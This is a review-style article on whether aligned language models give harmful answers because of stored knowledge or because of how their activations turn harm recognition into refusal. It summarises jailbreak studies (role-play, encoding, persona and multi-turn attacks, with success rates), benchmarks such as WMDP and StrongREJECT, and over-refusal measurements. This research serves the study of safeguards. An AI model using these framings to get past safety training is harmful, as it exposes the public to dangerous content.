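# Whether harmful answers from aligned language models come from what the model knows or from how its activations use it

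## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. The companies that build these models train them to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as making weapons or breaking into computer systems, and researchers call models trained this way "aligned." Aligned models still answer some harmful requests. Researchers have offered three explanations, each of which calls for a different fix: the model stores dangerous facts, it does not detect that the request is harmful, or it detects the harm but its internal computation fails to produce a refusal.

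*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple case from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The researchers asked o3, one of OpenAI's models, for technical figures on igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. When the request read like an engineering exercise, o3 worked out the figures. When it asked for the same information more bluntly, o3 refused. In the reasoning it writes out before answering, the model treated the first request as a design calculation. It identified the second as a request for instructions for an explosive or incendiary device and concluded that policy ruled them out.

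Nobody retrained o3 between the two prompts, so it had the same knowledge of circuits, fireworks and company policy both times. Apart from chance in how a model picks its words, the difference between its answers must come from what the network computed from each prompt.

The written reasoning suggests that o3 missed the danger in the exercise, but this is weak evidence. Ding, Fan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* that such text is not a direct record of the model's computation. They also warn that an unsafe answer proves only that a safeguard failed, not where it failed. Other failures look the same as o3's from the outside but different in the models' internal states. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) put harmful requests that models refused when asked plainly into a role-play frame. Where the frame got past the refusal,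 the models' internal states still strongly separated harmful from harmless requests at the words of the request, but the separation weakened at the point where the answer begins.

Constantin (July 2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that researchers at the technology company Cisco got past the safeguards of major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates as high as 88%.

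### Weights and activations

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights, and afterward they stay fixed, whatever the prompt. An activation is a number the network computes while processing a particular text, so activations change with every prompt.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token position. This vector, called the residual stream, starts as a plain encoding of the token, and each layer in turn reads it and adds to it. A standard layer has an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. For each token, the attention block computes how relevant the earlier tokens are and brings in a mixture of information from their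 positions. The MLP block then transforms the information at each position separately. Researchers have traced much of a model's recall of facts to MLP blocks.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the two steps as follows, leaving out a rescaling operation that does not matter here. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream on arrival at layer $\ell$, then

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

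Since every block only adds, the state at any depth equals the initial encoding $h_0$ plus the sum of everything the blocks have written so far:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big).$$

Researchers can experiment on the inside of a transformer by isolating one block's output, deleting or replacing it, and observing how the answer changes. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. A refusal therefore begins as a high probability for an opening such as "I'm sorry".

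The weights hold what the model has learned, but a fact stored in an MLP block affects an answer only if the activations reaching that block retrieve it. The same is true of anything the model has learned about harm.

### Pretraining and safety training

Developers train a language model's weights in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months of computing on billions or trillions of examples. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge and no particular tendency to refuse requests. Some of that knowledge is dangerous unless the developer filtered out the relevant text beforehand.

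Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, and safety training is the part of it that deals with harmful requests. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people or other models write good responses and the network learns to imitate them. For a prompt $q$ with a target response $y$, training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to each token of the response, given the tokens before it. For a harmful prompt the target may be a refusal.

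In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from its version from before this training, so that the model stays fluent.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses comparisons too, but does without the reward model. Given a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, it lowers

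$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid q)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid q)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a copy of the model from before this stage, $\sigma$ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how closely the model must stay to the copy. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. DPO needs no new answers from the model during training. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out that this removes work that the usual form of RLHF requires.

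Developers combine these methods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering the pretraining text, then training a separate model for safety with SFT and reinforcement learning and merging its behaviour into the final system. The post-training methods all score the model on what it writes, without checking whether training removed a dangerous fact from the weights or whether the model refused because it detected the harm.

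### Refusal and jailbreak

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked. A model over-refuses when it declines a harmless request, for example because the request contains an alarming word. Any measure of safety has to count over-refusals as well as harmful answers, since otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) counts both and also tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques.

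The usual definition of a jailbreak comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). In that paper, a restricted behaviour is anything a model's safety training teaches it to avoid. Given a prompt P that asks for such behaviour, a jailbreak attack submits a modified prompt P′ to try to get an on-topic response to P. The word now also covers editing the network's activations or weights without changing the prompt.

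Wei and colleagues scored responses for being on topic without grading their accuracy, so a model that supplied a useless recipe would count as jailbroken. This method is sensible for studying refusal, but it provides little evidence about how much dangerous knowledge a model has.

### Three explanations and what they predict

According to the knowledge explanation, a model gives harmful answers because it stores harmful knowledge, meaning facts and procedures that could help someone cause serious harm, and the remedy is to remove that knowledge. According to the recognition explanation, the fault is in harm recognition, the ability to tell that a request or text is harmful, which some papers call safety knowledge. According to the activation explanation, the model has the relevant knowledge, but when it fails, its activations do not turn harm recognition into refusal.

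| Explanation | If someone removes the harmful facts | If someone asks the model whether the request is harmful | If someone changes the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Harmful answers lose their substance, and the problem is solved | Either reply is possible | Refusals may come or go, but the danger lasts as long as the facts do |
| Recognition | The model still tries to help, with poorer content | It calls the request harmless | Supplying the missing signal of harm brings refusal back |
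| Activation | The model still tries to help, with poorer content | It calls the request harmful, though it would answer it | The signal of harm is already there, and restoring its effect on the answer brings refusal back |

None of these tests settles the question alone. On any of the three views, removing facts should make harmful answers less useful, because a model cannot explain facts it lacks. Whether the model still attempts to help is more informative. Some harmful behaviour, such as abuse and threats, needs no special facts. It depends on a propensity, a tendency to behave in a certain way, which removing chemistry knowledge will not change.

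Asking the model has a subtler flaw, because the question is itself input and changes the activations. *R1-ACT* (2025), a study of models that reason at length before answering, attributes their unsafe output to safety knowledge that is stored but inactive during reasoning. In one of its tests, the models gave safer answers when told to judge the request first. This result fits the activation explanation well, but it shows only that the models can recognise harm when told to look for it. Finding out whether they had recognised it on the runs that went wrong requires reading the activations during those runs.

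Changing the activations can also mislead, because the right change should restore refusal under both the recognition and the activation explanations. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a way to distinguish the two. They steered the model by adding chosen vectors to its activations, then had it say whether the prompt could cause harm. Steering harmless prompts along one direction in activation space made the model judge them harmful, while steering along another, the refusal direction, tended to produce refusals without changing the judgement. If judgement and refusal can change separately, a model could judge a prompt harmful without refusing it, as the activation explanation requires.

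The three explanations can each be right about different requests. They are easy to confuse because "the model lacks knowledge" can mean either that it lacks dangerous facts or that it can't recognize harm. Lacking dangerous facts makes a model safer, since it may agree to help but have nothing to offer, while failing to recognize harm makes it more dangerous because it will provide whatever it has.

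The two can also conflict in training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, a forum with little moderation, in shares from 0 to 25%. More 4chan text made the raw models more toxic, but also better at detecting toxicity. It also made the toxicity easier to remove afterwards. Under steering, models trained on some 4chan text wrote less toxic output than models trained on none, as long as the share of 4chan text stayed below a threshold. Earlier experiments in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) had found that filtering out toxic text lowers both a model's tendency to produce it and its ability to identify it.

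This may not carry over well to weapons. Recognising an insult takes much the same knowledge as writing one, but recognising that a request for a nerve agent is dangerous takes far less chemistry than answering it. It may therefore be possible to remove the knowledge a model needs to answer such requests without removing its ability to recognise them as dangerous.

### The two hypotheses of *Jailbroken*

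*Jailbroken* appeared in July 2023, when users were already sharing ways to get around ChatGPT's refusals, and it gave the first widely used explanation of why they work. Wei and colleagues proposed two ways safety training can fail.

One proposed explanation for harmful answers is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Some attacks demand a form of reply that leaves little room for a refusal. The model has learned to follow instructions about form that look harmless, and once it has begun a reply in a helpful tone, its pretraining makes it more likely to continue than to reverse abruptly.

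Their other hypothesis was mismatched generalisation. Pretraining is much broader than safety training, so a model learns abilities, such as reading text in an unusual encoding, that its safety examples don't cover. It can then understand a harmful request in that form but hasn't been trained to refuse it.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" tested 30 methods, including controls, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful prompts from the companies' safety testing. When asked directly, GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to 3% of the prompts and Claude to none. The strongest combination of techniques raised this to 94% for GPT-4 and 81% for Claude, and at least one attack worked on each model for every prompt. The researchers also tried 317 prompts they had not seen while designing the attacks, and at least one of the top three attacks worked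 on 96% of them for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude.

Keeping the structure of one attack on form but replacing its wording with something neutral reduced GPT-4's rate of harmful answers from 22% to 6%. That supports the competing objectives hypothesis, though with 32 prompts the difference is only about five answers. An encoding attack worked on 34% of prompts with GPT-4, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the encoded text. As the mismatched generalisation hypothesis predicts, GPT-4's greater ability exposed it to an attack that its safety training did not cover.

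Competing objectives resembles the activation explanation, because the model can recognise a request as harmful and still answer it when other objectives outweigh its tendency to refuse. Mismatched generalisation is closer to the recognition explanation, but the match is looser, because a model might recognise the harm in an encoded request without having learned to refuse in that setting. Neither hypothesis resembles the knowledge explanation, because both assume that the model can do the harmful thing. The paper's running example, a question about which tools would cut down a stop sign, shows why they assume this, since no developer could sensibly remove a model's knowledge of saws.

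Wei and colleagues could not examine the internals of these commercial models and described their evidence as indirect. Later measurements partly support the match. In experiments with openly available models, *HARC* (2026) reports that a well-known persona attack, which *Jailbroken* had attributed to competing objectives, lowered the internal refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact. An attack that disguises the request as computer code lowered both signals. A third attack, which uses another model to rewrite the request, lowered the harmfulness signal but raised the refusal signal, a result that doesn't fit either hypothesis neatly.

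Data and training objectives can also explain only part of how a model fails. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took 25 mixtures of pretraining data and, for each, three one-billion-parameter models that differed only in the random seed of the pretraining run, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. They gave every model the same safety training twice, in two random orders, and tried some 3,200 jailbreak prompts on the resulting 150 models. Two copies of one pretraining run failed on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 between separate runs on the same data and 0.779 between runs on different data. The data mixture accounted for about half the variation between models in how often they failed, but which prompts a model failed on depended much more on the particular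 weights its pretraining run had produced than on the mixture.

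## What counts as harmful knowledge and how it is measured

A model has a piece of harmful knowledge if its weights store a dangerous fact or procedure. Researchers can test for this by checking whether the model produces the correct content more often than it would by guessing, when the prompt doesn't supply that content and the model doesn't refuse.

Harmful knowledge here means harmful facts stored in a model's weights, which is narrower than what people usually mean when they call a model dangerous. Building a weapon takes many facts in the right order, and combining them into a plan that works takes general reasoning, which the model also uses for harmless tasks. Willingness to answer is a propensity rather than knowledge. Facts from a pasted document or a search tool affect the activations while the model reads them, but may never have been in the weights. A harmful answer may draw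 on all of these, so measuring stored facts from a model's answers requires holding reasoning, willingness and outside information fixed.

### The WMDP benchmark

One widely used measure is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. Academics and consultants based the questions on scenarios of how an attacker might use a model, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

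A public exam on making weapons would reveal the facts it tests. Li and colleagues therefore asked about related knowledge instead. Some questions cover work that comes before a dangerous step, such as published research on making pathogens more transmissible. Others cover topics that border on sensitive ones, or a single component, such as the trigger mechanism of a cyberweapon.

Testing models on nearby facts works only if models that know those facts also tend to know the dangerous ones. The researchers checked this only in biology, using 122 questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after training meant to remove the knowledge.

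WMDP's biology questions mostly test recall. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning before answering raised the scores of Anthropic's Claude models by about one percentage point on these questions and 25 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A high WMDP score is therefore weak evidence that a model could combine the facts into a plan.

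### Guessing without the knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology part. Three language models given the options without the questions scored between 50% and 55%. All three got the same 405 of the 1,273 public biology questions right this way. The researchers removed those, leaving 868 that are harder to guess. Their 6.9-billion-parameter model, trained on unfiltered text, scored 52.8% on the full set and 43.2% on the reduced set.

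Some of the removed questions may have tested knowledge, since a model can sometimes pick out the one true statement among four without seeing the question. But choosing the longest option requires no knowledge of biology, so part of an ordinary WMDP score may reflect only how people tend to write exam answers.

O'Brien and colleagues also used a cloze test, which never shows the model the list of options. The researchers place each candidate answer after the question in turn and compute how probable the model makes it. For a question $q$ and a candidate answer $a$ made of tokens $a_1, a_2, \dots$, the test selects

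$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \; \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t} \log p(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}),$$

where $|a|$ is the answer's length. Without the division by length, long answers would lose merely because they contain more tokens, each of which lowers the total.

The cloze test is harder because the model can't compare the options. When the options are listed, a model with partial knowledge of the subject can rule out two and guess between the others, or use a cue such as one option being much longer. In a cloze test, the right answer has to be the most probable without that help. Some questions, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, make no sense in this form. Dropping them left 1,076 questions.

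Cloze scores can also be too low, because a model may know a fact but give little probability to the exact wording listed. The choice of format can change a study's conclusion. Models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text scored about 34% on the harder multiple-choice questions but around chance on the cloze test.

### Forcing a letter suppresses refusal

The multiple-choice format also affects whether a model refuses. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (November 2026) turned all 3,668 questions in the public version of WMDP into open-ended questions by removing the options and rewording where necessary. They asked two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, each question several times. Llama refused about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1%. When the same questions included the options and told the models to reply with a single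 letter, the models almost never refused, even where they had usually refused the open-ended version. They also chose the correct letter about as often on questions they tended to refuse in open-ended form as on questions they always answered.

The instruction to answer with a letter has more effect than the multiple-choice options. The researchers tested 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly in multiple-choice form. When the model saw the options without the instruction, the probability that it would begin with "I", the word that opens nearly all its refusals, was about 0.5. Adding the instruction cut this to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Three wordings gave similar results.

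Llama's activations also differed between the two question formats. Their cosine similarity to the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 on open questions that the model usually refused, but under 0.04 on the multiple-choice versions, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. Epifantsev and colleagues then switched off the ten attention heads (units within the attention blocks) that contributed most to producing an answer letter. The probability of a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, still far below 0.5, so these heads can explain only a small part of the effect. In Qwen, refusal did not return at all.

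Suppressing refusals helps measure stored knowledge, because a refusal would hide what the model has stored. But it also makes a WMDP score a poor measure of safety, since a model that picks the right multiple-choice answer may well refuse the same question from a user.

### Why a non-refusal does not prove knowledge

A useless reply to an open question can count as a success, as it can under the on-topic scoring in *Jailbroken*. Many early papers on jailbreaks counted any reply that didn't contain a refusal. One such paper reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into a little-used language. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce that result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* and got mostly vacuous or incoherent replies.

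They built a benchmark, StrongREJECT, to measure usefulness as well as compliance. It has 313 prompts in six categories, including violence, disinformation and illegal goods. Leading models refused all of them when asked plainly. The researchers chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that graders could check the replies and publishing them would reveal little. A language model then grades each reply:

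$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms are ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An incoherent reply with the lowest ratings scores 0, the same as a refusal.

Five people rated 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, StrongREJECT's scores differed from theirs by 0.08 on average. Scores from a simple search for refusal phrases differed by 0.58 and greatly overstated the attacks' success. The search's ranking of the attacks also correlated negatively with the human ranking.

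Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable as well as more willing to answer. To separate the two effects, they tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. Since Dolphin was already willing to answer, any change in the quality of its answers had to come from a change in ability. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in ordinary models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also tended to worsen GPT-4o's answers to harmless exam questions.

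StrongREJECT has a weakness as a test of knowledge because a convincing answer can be wrong. For example, a grader that can't check the chemistry in an answer may give a high score to one that is fluent but made up.

### The jailbreak tax

Judging whether a bomb design would work takes rare expertise, and judging whether a jailbreak made the design worse also requires a version of the model without safety training, which companies seldom provide. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems by using harmless subjects with known answers. The researchers took models that answered biology and mathematics questions, made them refuse those subjects, and then attacked the refusals. They could mark every answer right or wrong and compare the jailbroken model's accuracy with its original accuracy.

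The researchers made models refuse in three ways. They gave some models a standing instruction not to answer and fine-tuned others on examples of refusals. With the instruction, Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of school mathematics problems. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded arithmetic problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, so that the model's own safety training made it refuse. As a control, they reworded the same problems to be about unicorns and magic potions.

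The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that an attack destroys:

$$\mathrm{JTax} = \frac{\mathrm{BaseUtil} - \mathrm{JailUtil}}{\mathrm{BaseUtil}}.$$

BaseUtil is the original model's accuracy. JailUtil is the attacked model's accuracy on the questions where the attack got past the refusal. Excluding the other questions keeps a weak attack from being mistaken for a loss of ability.

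Across eight attacks and five benchmarks, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school problems. An attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt had a tax of 91%, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 8%. On the reworded problems, some attacks got an answer from Claude more than 99% of the time but reduced its accuracy by up to 26%.

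The models had not lost the knowledge. When the researchers simply told Llama to disregard the instruction to refuse, it regained its original accuracy in biology and mathematics. A wrong answer from a jailbroken model is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the relevant facts.

Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy about as much in larger Llama models as in smaller ones, but newer models lose less. Zhu and colleagues ran 28 attacks on five biology benchmarks and scored each attack by its best result across ten ways of asking. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the more capable Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Most of the attacks disguised the text with a cipher, and Haiku often failed to decode the question.

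Jailbreaks also reduced performance less on recall than on reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 12.0% on WMDP's biology questions and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. This difference is consistent with jailbreaks interfering more with combining facts than with retrieving them, but five benchmarks from one field are too few to settle the point.

### Three cases that test the definition

If a model gives a fluent, detailed but wrong recipe for a poison, the reply might hurt someone who tried to follow it, but it doesn't show whether the model has harmful knowledge. In one of Nikolić and colleagues' examples, a model correctly calculated a difference of 20 kilograms in a problem about ordinary cargo. When the problem was about drug trafficking and the researchers used a jailbreak to get an answer, the model wrote a detailed explanation that arrived at 7.

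If the model copies a correct answer from a document in the prompt, the answer isn't harmful knowledge by this definition, because the fact came from outside the weights. O'Brien and colleagues tested for this difference by asking models 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, with and without the abstract. Models trained on filtered text lacked much of the knowledge but answered well when given the abstract. Removing facts from the weights would not prevent such answers. But the researchers point out that someone who can give the model a search tool could often use the tool directly.

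A model that has learned harmful facts has harmful knowledge even if it always refuses to share them. Llama 3.1 70B refused nearly every mathematics problem when instructed to, but it could still do the mathematics. The knowledge explanation counts a model that has harmful knowledge but always refuses as dangerous, while the activation explanation counts it as working properly as long as it keeps refusing.

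### What high and low scores license

Studies of jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate, the share of requests for which at least one reply counts as a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) showed how much this rate depends on how success is measured. The researchers tried eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 harmful requests for each. Translating requests into little-used languages succeeded in 96.0% of cases when success meant the absence of refusal phrases, but in only 2.7% when a language model graded the same attack by StrongREJECT's criteria. In 31 of the 50 replies that the researchers read from one model, it had merely translated the request back into English.

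The number of attempts matters as well. If each attempt has an independent probability $p$ of success, the probability of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success ($p$ = 1%), the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues put the 50 requests to Llama 2 7B with no jailbreak. When the model answered each request once, none of the answers counted as a success under any of their three grading methods. When it answered each request 100 times, the success rate was 100% when graded by checking for refusal phrases, 50% by StrongREJECT's criteria, and about 42% by one researcher's informal reading.

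The weights stayed the same, so the rise from 0% to 50% can't come from a difference in stored knowledge. A low attack success rate may mean only that the model refuses reliably. A high rate shows that the model will comply and, if the grading is strict, that its answers look useful. Neither rate measures whether the answers are true. Nguyen and colleagues caution that their results are not direct evidence about what the weights contain.

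WMDP scores are better evidence about stored facts, especially when the answers are hard to guess and a cloze test gives similar results. A high score then suggests that the model knows facts close to the dangerous ones. Li and colleagues caution that such a model may still be unable to combine these facts into the steps needed to make a weapon.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with one. That inference is reasonable for a model that nobody has altered to do badly on the test, but weaker for one that has been through unlearning, which may leave knowledge in the network that no longer shows in its answers. They therefore also tested their altered models with probes, small classifiers trained to predict the correct option from a model's activations.

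## Whether the model knows that a request is harmful

Recognizing that a request is harmful sometimes requires factual knowledge. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The model refused, although it will advertise either product alone. Nothing in the request's wording is alarming, so to detect the danger the model must have learned that the two products give off a toxic gas when mixed.

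A model can also recognise harm and answer anyway, or refuse without having recognised anything. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, sorts replies to harmful requests accordingly:

| | The model refuses | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| The reply shows awareness of the hazard | Genuine refusal | Informed compliance |
| The reply shows no awareness of it | Blind refusal | Deflection |

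The activation explanation predicts that models recognize the hazard in a request and answer anyway, while the recognition explanation predicts that they answer when they miss the hazard. A model may detect a hazard without mentioning it, so researchers use more direct tests of whether the model recognized it.

### Three tests of harm recognition

The simplest test is to ask the model a yes-or-no question about whether a request is harmful. This works on any model, including commercial ones whose internals outsiders cannot inspect.

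A finer test compares probabilities. Researchers write the beginning of a verdict on the request, stop just before the deciding word, and look at the scores $z$ that the model gives to "harmful" and "benign" as the next token. For a request $q$, the harm score is

$$s(q) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{harmful}}}}{e^{z_{\text{harmful}}} + e^{z_{\text{benign}}}}.$$

They then compute the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depends only on how the requests are ranked, so a model that leans towards "benign" for every request can still get a high value.

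Both of these tests put a question about harm into the prompt, while the remaining one leaves the prompt alone. Researchers run the request as a user would send it, save the model's hidden states (its activations at a chosen layer and token), and train a probe to predict from them whether the request is harmful. In its simplest form the probe computes

$$\hat p = \sigma(w^\top h + b),$$

where $h$ is the saved activation vector, $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability, and training sets $w$ and $b$. This test can examine the very run in which the model gave a harmful answer. Its weakness is that the probe learns from labelled examples, and may pick up some feature of the text that happens to go with the label, such as its phrasing.

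### Reasoning models that tell harm apart and comply

*R1-ACT* applied the yes-or-no question and the probability comparison to two of DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, small reasoning models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The tests used 50 harmful and 50 benign queries from WildJailbreak, a collection of plain and disguised requests. The reasoning models separated harmful from benign queries about as well as two ordinary chat models of similar size.

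The models behaved far worse than this would suggest. The 7-billion-parameter model complied with 74.4% of 310 harmful requests from StrongREJECT and 86.0% of 250 from WildJailbreak. The larger model complied slightly more often on both. The researchers attributed this to how such models learn to reason: training rewards them for understanding a problem and then solving it, and neither step requires them to use what they know about safety.

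The recognition tests used 100 queries and the compliance tests used larger sets, so the results do not show, for each harmful request a model complied with, that the model would have called it harmful. If the 100 queries were typical, the models must have complied with many requests they would have called harmful, since they complied with most harmful requests. But they could still have misjudged some of the requests they complied with.

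Adding an instruction to judge each request first reduced the smaller model's compliance from 74.4% to 50.8% on StrongREJECT and from 86.0% to 58.4% on WildJailbreak. The larger model's compliance fell to 49.2% and 52.8%, respectively. These are large drops for one added instruction, though both models still complied about half the time.

### Stored knowledge or added caution

An instruction to judge the request might lead the model to use its stored knowledge when it answers, as the researchers believe, or it might just make the model more likely to refuse requests in general. In the second case, the model would also refuse more harmless requests, but the prompting experiment measured only compliance with harmful requests and problem-solving ability, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

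The training experiment in *R1-ACT* measured refusals of harmless requests. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 1,000 examples, 900 of which contain harmful requests. In each example, the reasoning restates the problem, judges in one sentence whether the request is harmful, and only then works on a solution or stops. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the judgements. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took 90 minutes on a single graphics processor.

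To find out which ingredients mattered, they also trained versions with some of them missing. The harmless requests in this comparison come from XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous but are not. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered | Average score in maths and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 99.6% | 72.6 |
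| Refusals only | 3.3% | 54.8% | 55.8 |
| Refusals with a harm judgement | 4.1% | 22.4% | 69.8 |
| The same, with 100 harmless examples | 17.1% | 69.6% | 69.5 |

Plain refusal training, which had no step where the model judged the request, cut harmful compliance the most. When training included the judgement step but no harmless examples, the model refused more than three quarters of the harmless questions. This is unsurprising because every judgement in its training data was "harmful," but it means that a model can learn to write out a judgement without assessing the request.

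When training included harmless examples, the smaller model answered harmless requests 52.5 percentage points more often than harmful ones. With refusal training alone the gap was 51.5 points, so the smaller model hardly became more selective. In the 8-billion-parameter model the gap grew from 63.1 to 78.2 points, which is better evidence for the researchers' account. Even there, the harmless examples may have caused the increase, rather than the judgement step, because no version combined them with plain refusals. The clearest benefit of the judgement step was that it preserved most of the maths and coding ability that plain refusal training destroyed.

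The large change in behaviour from 1,000 examples suggests that the models already had most of the knowledge they needed, but they did not have all of it. In two failures, the trained model acted on a wrong judgement about whether a request was harmful. In one, it judged a request about producing a toxic gas to be harmless because the user had framed it as educational, and it answered. In the other, it judged a question about how to "kill" a computer process to be potentially harmful, and it refused.

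### Harmful text inside harmless tasks

A request can pair a harmless instruction with harmful text. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,357 harmful texts to use in ordinary tasks such as translating, summarising or polishing. On average, the models produced harmful translations for just over half the texts. Across all tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced harmful output in 35.5% of cases, compared with 21.7% for the older GPT-4 Turbo.

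Whether a model should refuse such work is debatable, since a content moderator or a historian may need a hateful text translated. Chu and colleagues base their standard on a professional code under which human translators should refuse material that could harm the public.

A smaller experiment used 94 hateful texts, one task (translation) and six of the older models, and people marked the results. Telling the models to do a safety check first reduced the rate of harmful responses to below 5% in five of them. The sixth, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had translated every text without this instruction and still translated 27.7% with it. Telling the models to skip the check made little difference to most of them, as one would expect if they had not been checking already. The exception was GPT-4 Turbo, whose rate of harmful responses rose by 23.4 percentage points.

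In more than 93.5% of cases, the models acted on their own verdicts, refusing texts they had flagged and translating the rest. Chu and colleagues conclude that models can recognise harmful material but often process it without doing so, as "unwitting accomplices." This differs subtly from the diagnosis in *R1-ACT*, because a model that never examines the text has failed to recognise the harm on that occasion, even though it has the ability. The experiment cannot rule out that the models registered the harm and carried on, because nobody looked at their activations during the ordinary runs. It also included no harmless texts, so it cannot show how much of the improvement was general caution.

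### Reading harm from hidden states

Probes can test whether a model recognizes harm without prompting it to judge, and they do very well on familiar data. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a small classifier on the final-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are actually harmful with the share of harmful items flagged, was 99.1% on WildJailbreak and 82.7% and 83.5% on two other datasets. These scores are close to those of WildGuard, a dedicated safety model hundreds of times the classifier's size. However, the 99.1% covers only plain requests, because Khatri and colleagues left out WildJailbreak's disguised requests, which are the most relevant to jailbreaks.

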